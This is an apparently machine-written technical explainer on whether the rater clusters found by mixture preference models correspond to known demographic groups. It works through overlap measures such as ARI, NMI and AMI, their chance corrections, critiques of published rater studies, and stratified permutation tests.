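# Evaluating whether learned preference clusters correspond to known rater groups

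## What is compared, and what correspondence means

A preference model is a statistical model that learns which items, often chatbot responses, people prefer. It learns from the judgements of raters, who score items or choose between responses. Developers of large language models use preference models as reward models, whose scores substitute for human approval during training. The usual version learns one scale of approval for everybody. A newer family allows for several latent types, which are unobserved kinds of rater with different preferences. These models estimate how common each type is and which raters probably belong to it, using only the ratings and no information about the raters' ages, countries or politics. This raises the question of whether the resulting clusters correspond to groups that already had names, such as the young and the old or the left and the right.

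The comparison requires a record of who rated what, and some facts about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses on a slider that the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. Each score links to a pseudonymous profile that includes the rater's age, gender, education, religion and country, and to the rater's own statement of their values.

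A much smaller example is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose 100 raters each choose between a blunt response and a diplomatic one for each of four prompts. The model's only input is a file of these choices (rater 17, prompt 3, blunt). A second file, which the model is not given, lists a group label for each rater, here the age band (rater 17, under 40).

### From choices to types

The standard account of a single rater's choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a reward, and the probability of choosing response $a$ over $b$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a reward gap into a probability. A mixture reward model gives each latent type $k$ its own reward function $r_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the population. For a rater of unknown type,

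$$P(a \succ b)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(a)-r_k(b)\big).$$

Suppose type 1 makes up 60% of raters and has a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the blunt response, so its members choose that response 80% of the time. Type 2, the other 40%, has a gap of −0.85 and chooses it 30% of the time. Across the population, the blunt response wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of comparisons. A model with one reward function would fit that figure with a gap of 0.41, which matches neither type's gap.

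With more than two responses, the single model can't even fit the totals. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no single Bradley–Terry model can represent a mixture of them. Suppose half the raters have a gap of 2 between $a$ and $b$ and another gap of 2 between $b$ and $c$, while the other half are indifferent. Then $a$ beats $b$ 69% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ equally often. Under one Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, which implies that $a$ beats $c$ 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

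To get from the population to a particular person, the model applies Bayes' rule to all of that person's choices. If rater $i$ made choices $j = 1,\dots,m$, preferring $a_j$ to $b_j$ each time, the probability that he or she is of type $k$ is

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_{j}\sigma\big(r_k(a_j)-r_k(b_j)\big)}{\sum_{l}\pi_{l}\prod_{j}\sigma\big(r_{l}(a_j)-r_{l}(b_j)\big)}.$$

A rater who took the blunt response on three of the four prompts gets 0.6 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.0614 for type 1 and 0.4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.0076 for type 2. Dividing the first number by the sum gives 0.89. The full range looks like this:

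| Blunt responses chosen, out of four | Probability of type 1 | Cluster under hard assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 2 |

Soft assignment keeps the middle column. Hard assignment, which *Fair Model-based Clustering* (2026) defines as taking the most probable type, keeps only the last column. It therefore puts a rater who split two and two in the same cluster as a rater who never chose the blunt response. The rater who split two and two is almost equally likely to be either type, so hard assignment will put many such raters in the wrong cluster.

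In practice the analyst knows neither the reward functions nor the shares, so the fitting procedure has to estimate them together with the assignments. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do this with expectation–maximisation. Their algorithm starts from equal shares, computes every $\gamma_{ik}$, refits each type's model with each rater's choices weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$, resets each share to the average of the $\gamma_{ik}$, and repeats. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a hard version, which ignores the shares and assigns each rater to the type whose model has the lowest loss on that rater's choices. The analyst usually chooses the number of types. Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, infer it from the data using a model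 of whole rankings, and also report the probability that each pair of raters shares a cluster.

All of this depends on having several choices from the same person. If each of the 100 raters had made only one choice, 60 blunt choices would fit the 60/40 mixture and a uniform population in which everybody picks the blunt response 60% of the time equally well. Chidambaram and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear reward functions, one choice between two responses per rater doesn't identify the types, however many raters there are, but one choice among three responses does. They also assume that the prompts a rater sees are unrelated to the rater's type. This is reasonable when a researcher assigns prompts at random, but less so for PRISM, whose raters wrote their own.

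The unit of clustering also needs checking. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models in which each preference pair has its own latent type and the shares of the types vary by prompt. One person's choices can therefore fall under several types. This may well be the better model of how people behave, but it does not produce clusters of raters. Comparing its results with raters' ages or countries requires an added rule for summarising each rater.

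### Three claims under one word

"The clusters correspond to the groups" can mean that the same people fall into both (overlap), that cluster and group label predict ratings equally well, or that the people in each cluster have the same preferences as the people in the matching group. People often switch between these meanings, but it is easy to construct cases where one is true and another is false.

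Suppose 100 raters each judge ten pairs of responses that differ in tone and ten that differ in political slant. Half the raters prefer blunt answers and half prefer diplomatic ones. Half vote for one party and half for the other, with 25 raters in each combination. Every rater picks the response that matches their own preference or party 80% of the time. If a two-cluster model splits the raters by tone preference, knowing a rater's cluster predicts the tone pairs with 80% accuracy and the political pairs with 50%, for an average of 65%. Knowing the rater's party instead gives 50% and 80%, which also averages 65%. Cluster and party therefore predict choices equally well overall, even though each cluster is split evenly between the parties and the two groupings reflect different preferences.

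Now suppose that every voter of one party prefers blunt answers, every voter of the other prefers diplomatic ones, and the political pairs are removed from the data. The clusters would match the parties exactly, but the reward functions would reflect only a preference about tone. An analyst who named the clusters "conservative values" and "liberal values" would have no evidence for those names.

For the third case, suppose type 1 raters choose the first response on three items with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and type 2 raters with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The types differ by +0.5, +0.2 and −0.4. If 55% of younger raters and 45% of older raters are type 1, the age bands differ by +0.05, +0.02 and −0.04, which is the same pattern at a tenth of the size. The correlation between the two sets of differences is exactly 1. With two types, this happens whenever ratings depend only on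 type and the age bands differ in their mix of types. Yet guessing a rater's type from their age band succeeds only 55% of the time. A chart showing that "the clusters disagree about the same things as the generations do" can therefore be accurate even if the clusters and generations barely overlap.

Published results also show that clusters can predict ratings better than known groups do, whether or not the two overlap. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model write short descriptions of raters' values from their ratings, then sorted raters by which of a few descriptions best predicted their answers. The procedure used no demographic data. On OpinionQA, a collection of US survey answers, the clusters overlapped strongly with ideology, with one consisting almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly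 of liberals. Four such clusters still predicted held-out answers better than the raters' stated ideology did, so they contained predictive information that the label lacked. On DICES, in which 160 people judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic, four clusters had almost the same mix of raters on every recorded demographic attribute, yet just two clusters predicted better than country, the best single attribute. The descriptions for those two clusters mostly concerned how readily a rater takes offence.

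### How clusters and groups can relate

Overlap itself comes in several forms. The counts below show how two known groups of 50 raters each might spread over the clusters.

| Relation | Group A, by cluster | Group B, by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 50, 0 | 0, 50 |
| Nested | 30, 20, 0 | 0, 0, 50 |
| Cross-cutting | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| Partial | 40, 10 | 10, 40 |

In the nested row, a rater's cluster determines their group, but a member of group A could be in either of two clusters. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) treats each demographic group this way in its theory, as a mixture of latent subcommunities whose judgements can differ systematically. Nesting can also run the other way, as when four countries fall into two clusters and a rater's country determines their cluster. It would be odd to call either case a failure to correspond, though some measures of overlap penalise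 both heavily.

Cross-cutting means that the rater groups have the same mix of clusters, which need not be an even split. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*. They clustered 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not, and found no significant association between cluster and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country, each tested separately. They built the clusters from three figures per rater: how often the rater said yes, how often the rater agreed with the majority, and how balanced the rater's answers were. These figures separate lenient labellers from strict ones more directly than they separate views about sexism, so the clusters may be too coarse to show whether those views vary with age or gender.

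Most real tables are probably partial, and then the interesting question is how partial.

### Recorded groups and derived groups

Some known groups, such as age bands and party membership, come from a direct question, while others are themselves the output of clustering. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) divides the US public into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions on social and political values. The groups come from a cluster analysis of a survey of 10,357 adults (Pew Research Center, *About the Political Typology*). *That is Unacceptable* (2025) uses a questionnaire on moral values to sort 57 annotators into clusters of 41 and 16, then compares those clusters with gender, generation and role.

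A derived group depends on which questions the survey asked, how many groups the analysts chose, and how they handled people near a boundary. It also has assignment error. Suppose there are two equally common types, and the survey and the preference model are both meant to identify exactly those two. If each assigns 85% of people correctly and their errors are independent, the two labels agree for 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of raters. A reader who took the survey groups as fixed would attribute all the disagreement to the preference model. The comparison can also overstate correspondence. If the survey questions resemble the rated items, some overlap is close to guaranteed, because both groupings draw on the same answers.

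The distinction between recorded and derived labels isn't exact. PRISM asked raters to describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and Kirk and colleagues sorted the replies into categories by hand. Still, those categories are much closer to the raters' answers than labels produced by a cluster analysis of 30 questions.

### What hangs on the answer

Researchers use group labels to decide whom to recruit. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues matched their UK and US samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas elsewhere so that world regions had similar weight. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM assumes that diverse users will bring diverse preferences, but the researchers who built Community Alignment, a later dataset with 3,196 raters from five countries, dispute this. If preference clusters match the group labels, quotas on those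 labels secure a spread of preferences. If the clusters are unrelated to the labels, balancing the sample by age does not balance it by cluster, and the money might be better spent on more raters or more choices from each.

The choice of labels also determines whose preferences a model is checked against. In the earlier example of blunt and diplomatic responses, a chatbot that is always blunt gives 80% of type 1 raters and 30% of type 2 raters the response they prefer. If both age bands are 60% type 1, an audit by age will find that 60% of raters in each band get their preferred response. It will show no disparity, even though the type 2 raters, who make up 40% of each band, are badly served.

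The group labels are a point of comparison, not the truth that the clusters ought to recover. Network researchers treat the recorded attributes of a network's members in much the same way. A model has not failed if it finds a real division in taste that nobody thought to record. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a component which predicts preference comparisons well need not correspond to any stable value, community or social group. They regard explicit attributes as most defensible for defining and auditing a reference population. Attributes remain useful for this even when they predict very little, because a developer may owe equal service to old and young people whether or not their tastes differ.

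The order of the steps matters because a mistake in one can undermine those that follow. The analyst first chooses the groups, the items, the number of choices per rater, and either the number of clusters or a rule for selecting it. The analyst then fits the model without the group labels, since a model fitted with them would provide little independent evidence about them. The next step is to measure the overlap between clusters and groups, test it against chance, and correct for the noise that comes from having few choices per rater. The analyst then compares held-out predictions based on the clusters with those based on the labels. Finally, the analyst checks for artifacts, which are features of the study, other than the raters' preferences, that could have produced the match or mismatch.

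## Measuring the overlap between clusters and groups

Measuring overlap starts with a contingency table, which has a row for each known group, a column for each cluster and, in each cell, the number of raters who belong to both. Suppose a preference model has sorted 200 raters into two clusters, and half of the raters are under 40:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
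| 40 and over | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

This table has a purity of 0.70, a Cramér's V of 0.40, an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.16 and a normalized mutual information (NMI) of 0.12. A study that reports only one of these can make the match look strong or negligible, even if the value is calculated correctly.

### What each measure asks

Let $n_{gk}$ be the number of raters in both group $g$ and cluster $k$, $a_g$ the size of the group, $b_k$ the size of the cluster and $N$ the total number of raters, with $R$ groups and $C$ clusters. These counts assume hard assignment. Under soft assignment, each rater adds a fraction to every cluster's count, which is a problem for ARI and AMI because their chance corrections assume integer counts.

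Purity is the success rate of somebody who guesses each rater's group by naming the largest group in that rater's cluster:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_g n_{gk}.$$

Here the guess is right for 140 of 200 raters. Purity is the easiest measure to explain to an outsider, but it is only meaningful when compared with its floor, the share of raters in the largest group. Here the floor is half, because someone who knew nothing about the clusters could guess the largest group every time. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) describes purity as a mapping from the known groups to the clusters. This is the reverse of the version above and can give a different number.

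Cramér's V compares each count with the count to expect if clusters and groups were unrelated, which is $a_g b_k/N$:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,\min(R-1,\,C-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{g,k}\frac{(n_{gk}-a_g b_k/N)^2}{a_g b_k/N}.$$

Every expected count in the example is 50, so $\chi^2$ = 4 × 20²/50 = 32 and V = √(32/200) = 0.40. With two equal groups and two equal clusters, V equals the difference between the proportions of each group in a given cluster, here the 70% of younger raters in cluster 1 minus the 30% of older raters. V suits small tables and readers who are used to correlations.

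The Rand index works with pairs of raters. It is the share of pairs on which clusters and groups agree, either because the two raters share both a cluster and a group or because they share neither. Of the 19,900 pairs in the example, 5,700 share both and 5,800 share neither, which makes 58%. Random clusters of the same sizes would agree with the groups on 50%. ARI rescales the excess so that chance scores 0 and identical partitions score 1, giving (0.578 − 0.500)/(1 − 0.500) = 0.16. In terms of the table,

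$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{g,k}\binom{n_{gk}}{2}-E}{\tfrac12\left[\sum_g\binom{a_g}{2}+\sum_k\binom{b_k}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_g\binom{a_g}{2}\sum_k\binom{b_k}{2}}{\binom{N}{2}}.$$

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is a good choice when the clusters are similar in size and the question is whether the learned clusters and the known rater groups put the same people together.

The remaining measures use entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a label. For the groups it is $H(G)=-\sum_g (a_g/N)\ln(a_g/N)$, in units called nats because the logarithm is natural, and $H(K)$ is the same quantity for the clusters. Two equal groups have an entropy of 0.693. Once the cluster is known, the split is 70/30 and the uncertainty falls to 0.611. Mutual information is the reduction, here 0.082 nats:

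$$I=\sum_{g,k}\frac{n_{gk}}{N}\ln\frac{N\,n_{gk}}{a_g\,b_k}.$$

A figure of 0.082 means little without knowing how much uncertainty there was to remove, so analysts divide it by an entropy. The choice of entropy gives three measures:

$$\text{homogeneity}=\frac{I}{H(G)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{I}{H(K)},\qquad \text{NMI}=\frac{I}{\tfrac12\,[H(G)+H(K)]}.$$

Homogeneity is the share of the uncertainty about a rater's group that is removed by knowing their cluster. It reaches 1 when every cluster contains members of only one group. Completeness is the share of the uncertainty about a rater's cluster that is removed by knowing their group, and it reaches 1 when every group sits inside a single cluster. NMI is a compromise between the two for cases where neither partition has priority. In the example, all three have the same value, 0.12, because the groups and clusters have the same entropy.

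Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the value expected by chance, $E[I]$, from the top and bottom of NMI:

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\tfrac12\,[H(G)+H(K)]-E[I]}.$$

The correction is tiny for 200 raters in a two-by-two table, so AMI is also 0.12. AMI suits studies with many clusters or clusters of very different sizes.

The gap between 0.40 and 0.16 arises mostly because V and ARI are on different scales. V behaves like a correlation, and in a balanced two-by-two table ARI is close to the square of V (0.40² = 0.16). A threshold such as "above 0.3 is moderate" therefore can't carry over from one measure to the other.

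### The same measures on other tables

The overlap measures differ in more than scale when group sizes or the number of clusters vary. Each table below lists each group's count in every cluster, with a slash between groups.

| Counts | Purity | V | ARI | NMI | AMI | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial: 70, 30 / 30, 70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
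| Cross-cutting: 90, 90 / 10, 10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group split over clusters: 30, 20, 0 / 0, 0, 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Countries merged: 50, 0 / 50, 0 / 0, 50 / 0, 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Small group isolated: 90, 90, 0 / 0, 0, 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

In the cross-cutting table, groups of 180 and 20 divide evenly between two clusters of 100. The clusters contain no information about the groups, yet purity is 0.90 because the large group makes up 90% of each cluster. Purity can also miss a real association. If the small group had 15 members in one cluster and 5 in the other, its share would be three times as high in the first, and V would be 0.17. Purity would stay at 0.90 because the large group would still be the largest in both clusters. This makes purity a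 poor measure for minority groups, which are often the ones a study is looking for.

Cramér's V is 1 whenever each group falls entirely within one cluster or each cluster falls entirely within one group, so a V of 1 doesn't mean that clusters and groups are the same. For the four merged countries, only completeness (1) and homogeneity (0.50) show that the country determines the cluster and not the reverse.

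ARI and AMI differ when a small group has its own cluster and the large group splits in two. The split separates 8,100 pairs of large-group raters, and the small group contains only 190 pairs, so the split dominates the pair count. ARI falls to 0.27, while AMI is 0.51. Fränti likewise warns that with unbalanced sizes ARI mainly reflects agreement on the biggest clusters. That weighting is appropriate when the question is whether two randomly chosen raters would end up together, but it can hide the fact that the model found a group that makes up 10% of raters.

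### How much overlap chance produces

Mutual information can't be negative. Random unevenness in the table can therefore only push it upwards, and its average over unrelated partitions is above zero. The size of the effect follows from a standard result. The quantity $2N I$ is the likelihood-ratio statistic for a contingency table, and when clusters and groups are unrelated it roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $(R-1)(C-1)$ degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so

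$$E[I]\approx\frac{(R-1)(C-1)}{2N}.$$

The chance value rises with the number of clusters and groups, because they add cells that can be uneven by accident, and falls with the number of raters, because accidental unevenness averages out.

If a model sorts 160 raters from five equal groups into eight clusters of about 20 that are unrelated to the groups, the mutual information expected by chance is about 4 × 7/320 = 0.0875 nats. Dividing by 1.84, the mean of the two entropies (ln 5 = 1.61 and ln 8 = 2.08), gives an NMI of about 0.05. With two clusters instead of eight it would be about 0.01, and with 1,600 raters and eight clusters about 0.005. An analyst who tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest NMI will therefore tend to choose too many. The approximation needs several raters per cell and is too low when most cells are nearly empty.

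Other unadjusted measures have the same problem, sometimes worse. In the same random table, the mean of $\chi^2$ is about 28, so Cramér's V is about √(28/(160 × 4)) = 0.21, which many readers would interpret as a modest association. Purity would be a little over 0.3, and its minimum is 0.2. ARI and AMI are constructed to average zero on random tables.

That construction needs a definition of chance. ARI and AMI use random partitions with the observed cluster and group sizes. Lim (2024), in *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection*, objects that many algorithms don't hold cluster sizes fixed, and that other models of randomness can reverse the ranking of clusterings. This is a problem when comparing algorithms, but it seems less serious for a single fitted model and a recorded attribute, since shuffling the group labels among raters leaves both sets of sizes unchanged.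 A permutation test uses the same shuffling to give a chance level for any measure, including V and purity.

### The argument against normalized mutual information

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, argue that NMI has two separate biases. They treat mutual information as the reduction in the length of a message in which a sender tells a receiver which group each rater belongs to. If the receiver already knows the clusters and the contingency table, fewer possibilities remain and the message can be shorter. But the sender also has to send the contingency table, and the usual formula leaves out the length this adds.

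Mutual information leaves out the information needed to transmit the table of clusters against groups. This has little effect when the table is small, but a large one when every rater is a cluster of one. The table then lists each rater's group, so no further information is needed to identify the groups, and mutual information takes its maximum value although the clusters are useless. With two groups of 100, this clustering has a homogeneity of 1 and an NMI of 0.23, almost twice the NMI of the 70/30 table. Its ARI and AMI are both 0.

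They also object to the denominator. NMI divides by the average of two entropies, one of which belongs to the clustering under evaluation, so a clustering can score better or worse for reasons unrelated to how much information it carries about the groups. Suppose each cluster in the 70/30 table splits in two, and the four new clusters have 40, 30, 20 and 10 younger raters out of 50 each. The finer clusters carry more information about age, and mutual information rises from 0.082 to 0.106 nats. But the entropy of the clusters doubles, so NMI falls from 0.12 to 0.10.

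The two biases pull in opposite directions here, since leaving out the cost of the table favours many clusters and the symmetric denominator counts against them. Jerdee and colleagues don't regard this as a reason to leave NMI alone, because nothing makes the two cancel. Their remedy has two parts. They add the cost of the contingency table to the calculation, which gives what they call reduced mutual information, and they divide by the value for the known groups alone:

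$$\text{NMI}^{(A)}(c;g)=\frac{I(c;g)}{I(g;g)},$$

where $c$ is the clustering, $g$ is the group labelling and $I$ is the reduced version. If $I$ were plain mutual information, this would be homogeneity. The result is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for unrelated clusters, and never ranks two clusterings differently from the undivided measure.

Jerdee and colleagues tested six measures on random networks with known communities, checking which of three community-detection algorithms scored highest on each. Where communities were hard to detect, standard NMI mostly gave the highest score to a setting that found far too many of them on the smaller networks, while the reduced asymmetric measure gave it to a setting that did not. Plain homogeneity did even worse than NMI. Both leave out the information needed to describe the contingency table, and homogeneity has no denominator to offset the omission.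 Switching from NMI to homogeneity without also correcting for chance is therefore risky. Jerdee and colleagues also criticise AMI because most random tables are nearly uniform while real ones are not, so averaging over random tables misestimates this information. In their tests, though, the adjusted and reduced measures gave fairly similar results. For a rater study with a handful of clusters and several hundred people, choosing between them is unlikely to change a conclusion, but using raw NMI instead might.

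Lim proposes an alternative, resampled mutual information, which takes pairs of raters drawn at random and computes the NMI between whether they share a cluster and whether they share a group. The underlying table is always two by two, however many clusters there are, so the measure needs no correction term. In Lim's simulations, random clusters scored near zero at every cluster count. The measure also gives low scores, only 0.02 for the 70/30 table. Lim compared the measures on face-to-face contacts among 217 office workers in 12 departments, and in this comparison the choice of measure alone changed which solution scored best. With the same data and algorithm, NMI was highest for a solution with 17 clusters, an older form of reduced mutual information for one with 4, and AMI, ARI and the resampled measure for one with 10.

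Fränti recommends replacing this family with measures that match whole clusters. Clustering accuracy pairs each cluster with at most one group, choosing the pairs that put the most raters in matched cells. It gives 0.70 for the 70/30 table. For the cross-cutting table it gives 0.50, where purity gave 0.90, because only one cluster can now be paired with the large group. The centroid index counts the clusters without a proper counterpart. These measures suit benchmark data, where a correct answer exists and every departure from it is an error. They fit less well when the known groups are only a point of comparison. For the four countries in two clusters, clustering accuracy is 0.50, as though half the raters were misplaced, even though each country falls entirely within one cluster.

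### Overlap in published studies

Studies of raters have often used their own measures of overlap. Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, used two datasets, including one in which 784 people had judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. They trained models without demographic data to predict each person's judgement of each sentence, and clustered the models' internal representations of those predictions. They then compared the clusters with the annotators' political leaning and education.

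Their main measure was average purity, which they found "largely inconclusive". The highest values, 0.71 for both attributes, came from a configuration whose clusters were barely separated. The averages are also hard to interpret. Purity weighted by cluster size can't fall below the share of the largest group, and left-leaning annotators made up 44.3% of the total, but several of the reported averages for political leaning are below that share, the lowest being 0.36. Either the average gives small clusters the same weight as large ones, or the judgements have a different political mix from the people who made them.

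Vitsakis and colleagues also called a cluster "prototypical" if its share of a label differed from the whole dataset's share by a threshold of ±10%. This rule doesn't account for cluster size. If the threshold means percentage points, a random cluster of 20 people will differ from the 44.3% figure by that much about 37% of the time, and a random cluster of 200 people less than 1% of the time. Their best model produced 19 clusters, of which 7 were prototypical for political leaning and 4 for education. Whether 7 out of 19 is impressive depends on how many people are in each cluster. Some clusters do seem to reflect more than chance. In the other dataset, on global warming, a minority label that covered 21% of the data made up 60% of one cluster.

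These clusters, like MiCRo's, also group single judgements rather than raters, so someone who judged more sentences counts for more. If every rater in the 70/30 table contributed 20 judgements, and each rater's judgements all fell in one cluster, the counts would become 1,400 and 600. V and NMI would not change, but the chance formula would use 4,000 instead of 200 and give a value 20 times too small. The table would then look far more reliable than a sample of 200 people justifies. Clusters of judgements may also not reflect shared opinions. When Vitsakis and colleagues inspected the clusters from one of their methods, they found that most had formed around the identity codes of individual annotators or the similarity of the sentences.

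Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) clustered people in *You Are What You Annotate*. They represented each of 1,481 sentiment raters by an average over the labels that person had given, chose five clusters by looking at a plot, and reported the "most prevalent" age, gender, income and so on for each cluster. To keep common demographic labels from ranking first in every cluster, they multiplied each label's count in a cluster by the total number of raters divided by the number with that label, which is $N n_{gk}/a_g$ in the notation above. Dividing this by the cluster's size would give lift, the ratio of a label's observed count to its expected count, so the weighting ranks labels within a cluster exactly as lift does.

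Lift is unstable for rare labels. If a cluster of 300 contains one of only two raters aged over 100, and 100 of the 400 raters in their sixties, the weighted counts are 1,481 × 1/2 = 740 for the over-100s and 1,481 × 100/400 = 370 for the sixties. A single rater therefore makes "100+" the cluster's most prevalent age. Something like this probably happened, because one of the five published profiles is aged 100+, nonbinary and without a high-school education. The procedure also gives every cluster a profile, because some label always has the highest weighted count, so random clusters would get five distinct profiles as well.

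More recent work has not settled on a standard either. Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, tested 11 hate-speech classifiers on two datasets. For each classifier they grouped annotators by how its uncertainty varied across that person's labels, using four clusters to match four demographic groups (white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women). They then measured how much the demographic mix differed between clusters with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, weighted by cluster size:

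$$\text{JSD}=\sum_k\frac{b_k}{N}\sum_g\frac{n_{gk}}{b_k}\ln\frac{n_{gk}/b_k}{a_g/N}.$$

The cluster sizes cancel, leaving mutual information. The measure therefore has the same chance value as mutual information, which for a four-by-four table is 4.5/N nats. Ranking classifiers on the same dataset is reasonably safe, because the annotators and the number of clusters are the same for all of them. But the finding that divergence is higher on one corpus than on the other needs a correction for the number of annotators before it can be used as evidence about demographics. Urbinati and colleagues also describe one classifier as having negative values, which this formula can't produce, so the published ranking presumably involves some rescaling. Since the clusters reflect where a classifier is uncertain, a match with demographic groups would be evidence about the classifier more than about the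 annotators' preferences.

*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) is a better example of reporting, though not of interpretation. Yokota and Nakao asked 837 people in the United States to choose twenty times between two hypothetical hiring systems, then estimated how much each person cared about seven measures of accuracy and fairness. They found five clusters, with 377, 368, 41, 29 and 22 members, and treated a lift below 0.75 or above 1.25 as a notable association. By this rule, the cluster of 22 is notably associated with high income (lift 1.94) and the cluster of 29 with being non-white (lift 1.88).

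Yokota and Nakao published every count, so anyone can check the total overlap. For income, V is 0.12, compared with about 0.07 expected by chance. Knowing a person's cluster removes about 1% of the uncertainty about their income band, and purity is 0.68 against a floor of 0.67. For race, V is 0.08, hardly above chance, and the lift of 1.88 reflects six people where about three would be expected. Yokota and Nakao advise caution about the smallest cluster. Its income result may well be real, since 14 of its 22 members had high incomes and about 7 would be expected by chance. But the cluster is small, and the two clusters that contain 89% of the participants have almost the same income mix as the whole sample.

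### What to report

The most useful result to publish is the full table showing how many raters fall into each combination of cluster and group. A five-by-eight table is small, and readers can use it to compute any measure they prefer. The report should also include one chance-adjusted measure. AMI is the safer default because cluster sizes are rarely equal, but ARI is a reasonable alternative when they are. Choosing the measure before seeing the results removes the temptation to pick whichever of 0.70 and 0.12 suits the argument.

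An adjusted measure doesn't show whether clusters are nested within groups or groups within clusters, so the report also needs a directional measure, chosen according to how the result will be used. Someone who wants to name a cluster after a group needs homogeneity, because the name is only fair if most of the cluster belongs to the group. Someone who plans to recruit by country to cover all the clusters needs completeness, which measures how much a rater's country reveals about their cluster. With many clusters or few raters, the report should give the value expected by chance alongside either measure. The directional form of AMI that Jerdee and colleagues include in their tests accounts for both direction and chance in one number.

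## Testing whether the overlap exceeds chance

ARI and AMI average zero when clusters and groups are unrelated, but a single comparison can still score well above zero by chance. If an analyst finds an ARI of 0.10, a permutation test can estimate how often chance alone would produce a value at least that high. The test repeatedly shuffles the group labels among raters and recomputes the ARI each time.

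### Shuffling the group labels

1. Fit the preference model and fix every rater's cluster.
2. Compute the chosen measure with the real group labels.
3. Shuffle the labels among the raters.
4. Recompute the measure, then repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles whose overlap is at least as large as the real one.

The model needs no refitting after a shuffle, because it never used the labels. If $T$ is the observed measure and $T_b$ its value in shuffle $b$ of $m$, the p-value is

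$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{m+1}.$$

Barber and Ramdas (2026) use this form in *Monte Carlo testing*. The added 1 counts the real arrangement of labels, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. Without it, an analyst could report a p-value of zero after a few hundred shuffles.

Suppose 20 raters are split evenly between two age bands and between two clusters, and cluster 1 contains seven younger raters and three older ones. V is 0.40, as it was for the 70/30 table of 200 raters. About 18% of shuffles give a split at least this uneven, so the match could easily be luck. With the same proportions, only 0.4% of shuffles give a split at least this uneven for 60 raters, and fewer than one in a million do for 200.

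The analyst has to choose the overlap measure in advance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers permutation tests in general and fixes the test statistic before observing the data. Computing ARI, AMI, V-measure and purity, then reporting the smallest of the four p-values, makes a false positive more likely.

### When raters are not interchangeable

Shuffling assumes that the labels are exchangeable among raters, meaning that if labels and clusters were unrelated, every reassignment of the labels would have been as likely as the real one. This assumption fails when a third feature of the study affects both the label and the cluster, as language does in the next table.

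| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English, under 40 | 64 | 16 |
| English, 40 and over | 16 | 4 |
| Spanish, under 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Spanish, 40 and over | 16 | 64 |

Cluster 1 contains 80% of the English raters and 20% of the Spanish raters in each age band, so age makes no difference within either language. But most of the English raters are young, so the combined table has 68 younger and 32 older raters in cluster 1, and V is 0.36. If labels were shuffled freely across both languages, fewer than one shuffle in 100,000 would give a V at least that large.

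The analyst can correct for this by shuffling within strata, which are groups of raters who share the confounding feature. Here, that means shuffling ages separately among the English raters and the Spanish raters. Each shuffled table then keeps the link between age and language, and more than half of them show at least as much overlap as the real one. *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (2019) also permutes separately within each level of an attribute. Rater studies commonly stratify by the set of items a person saw, language, or recruitment wave. Stratifying by language narrows the test to whether age matches the clusters among people who share a language.

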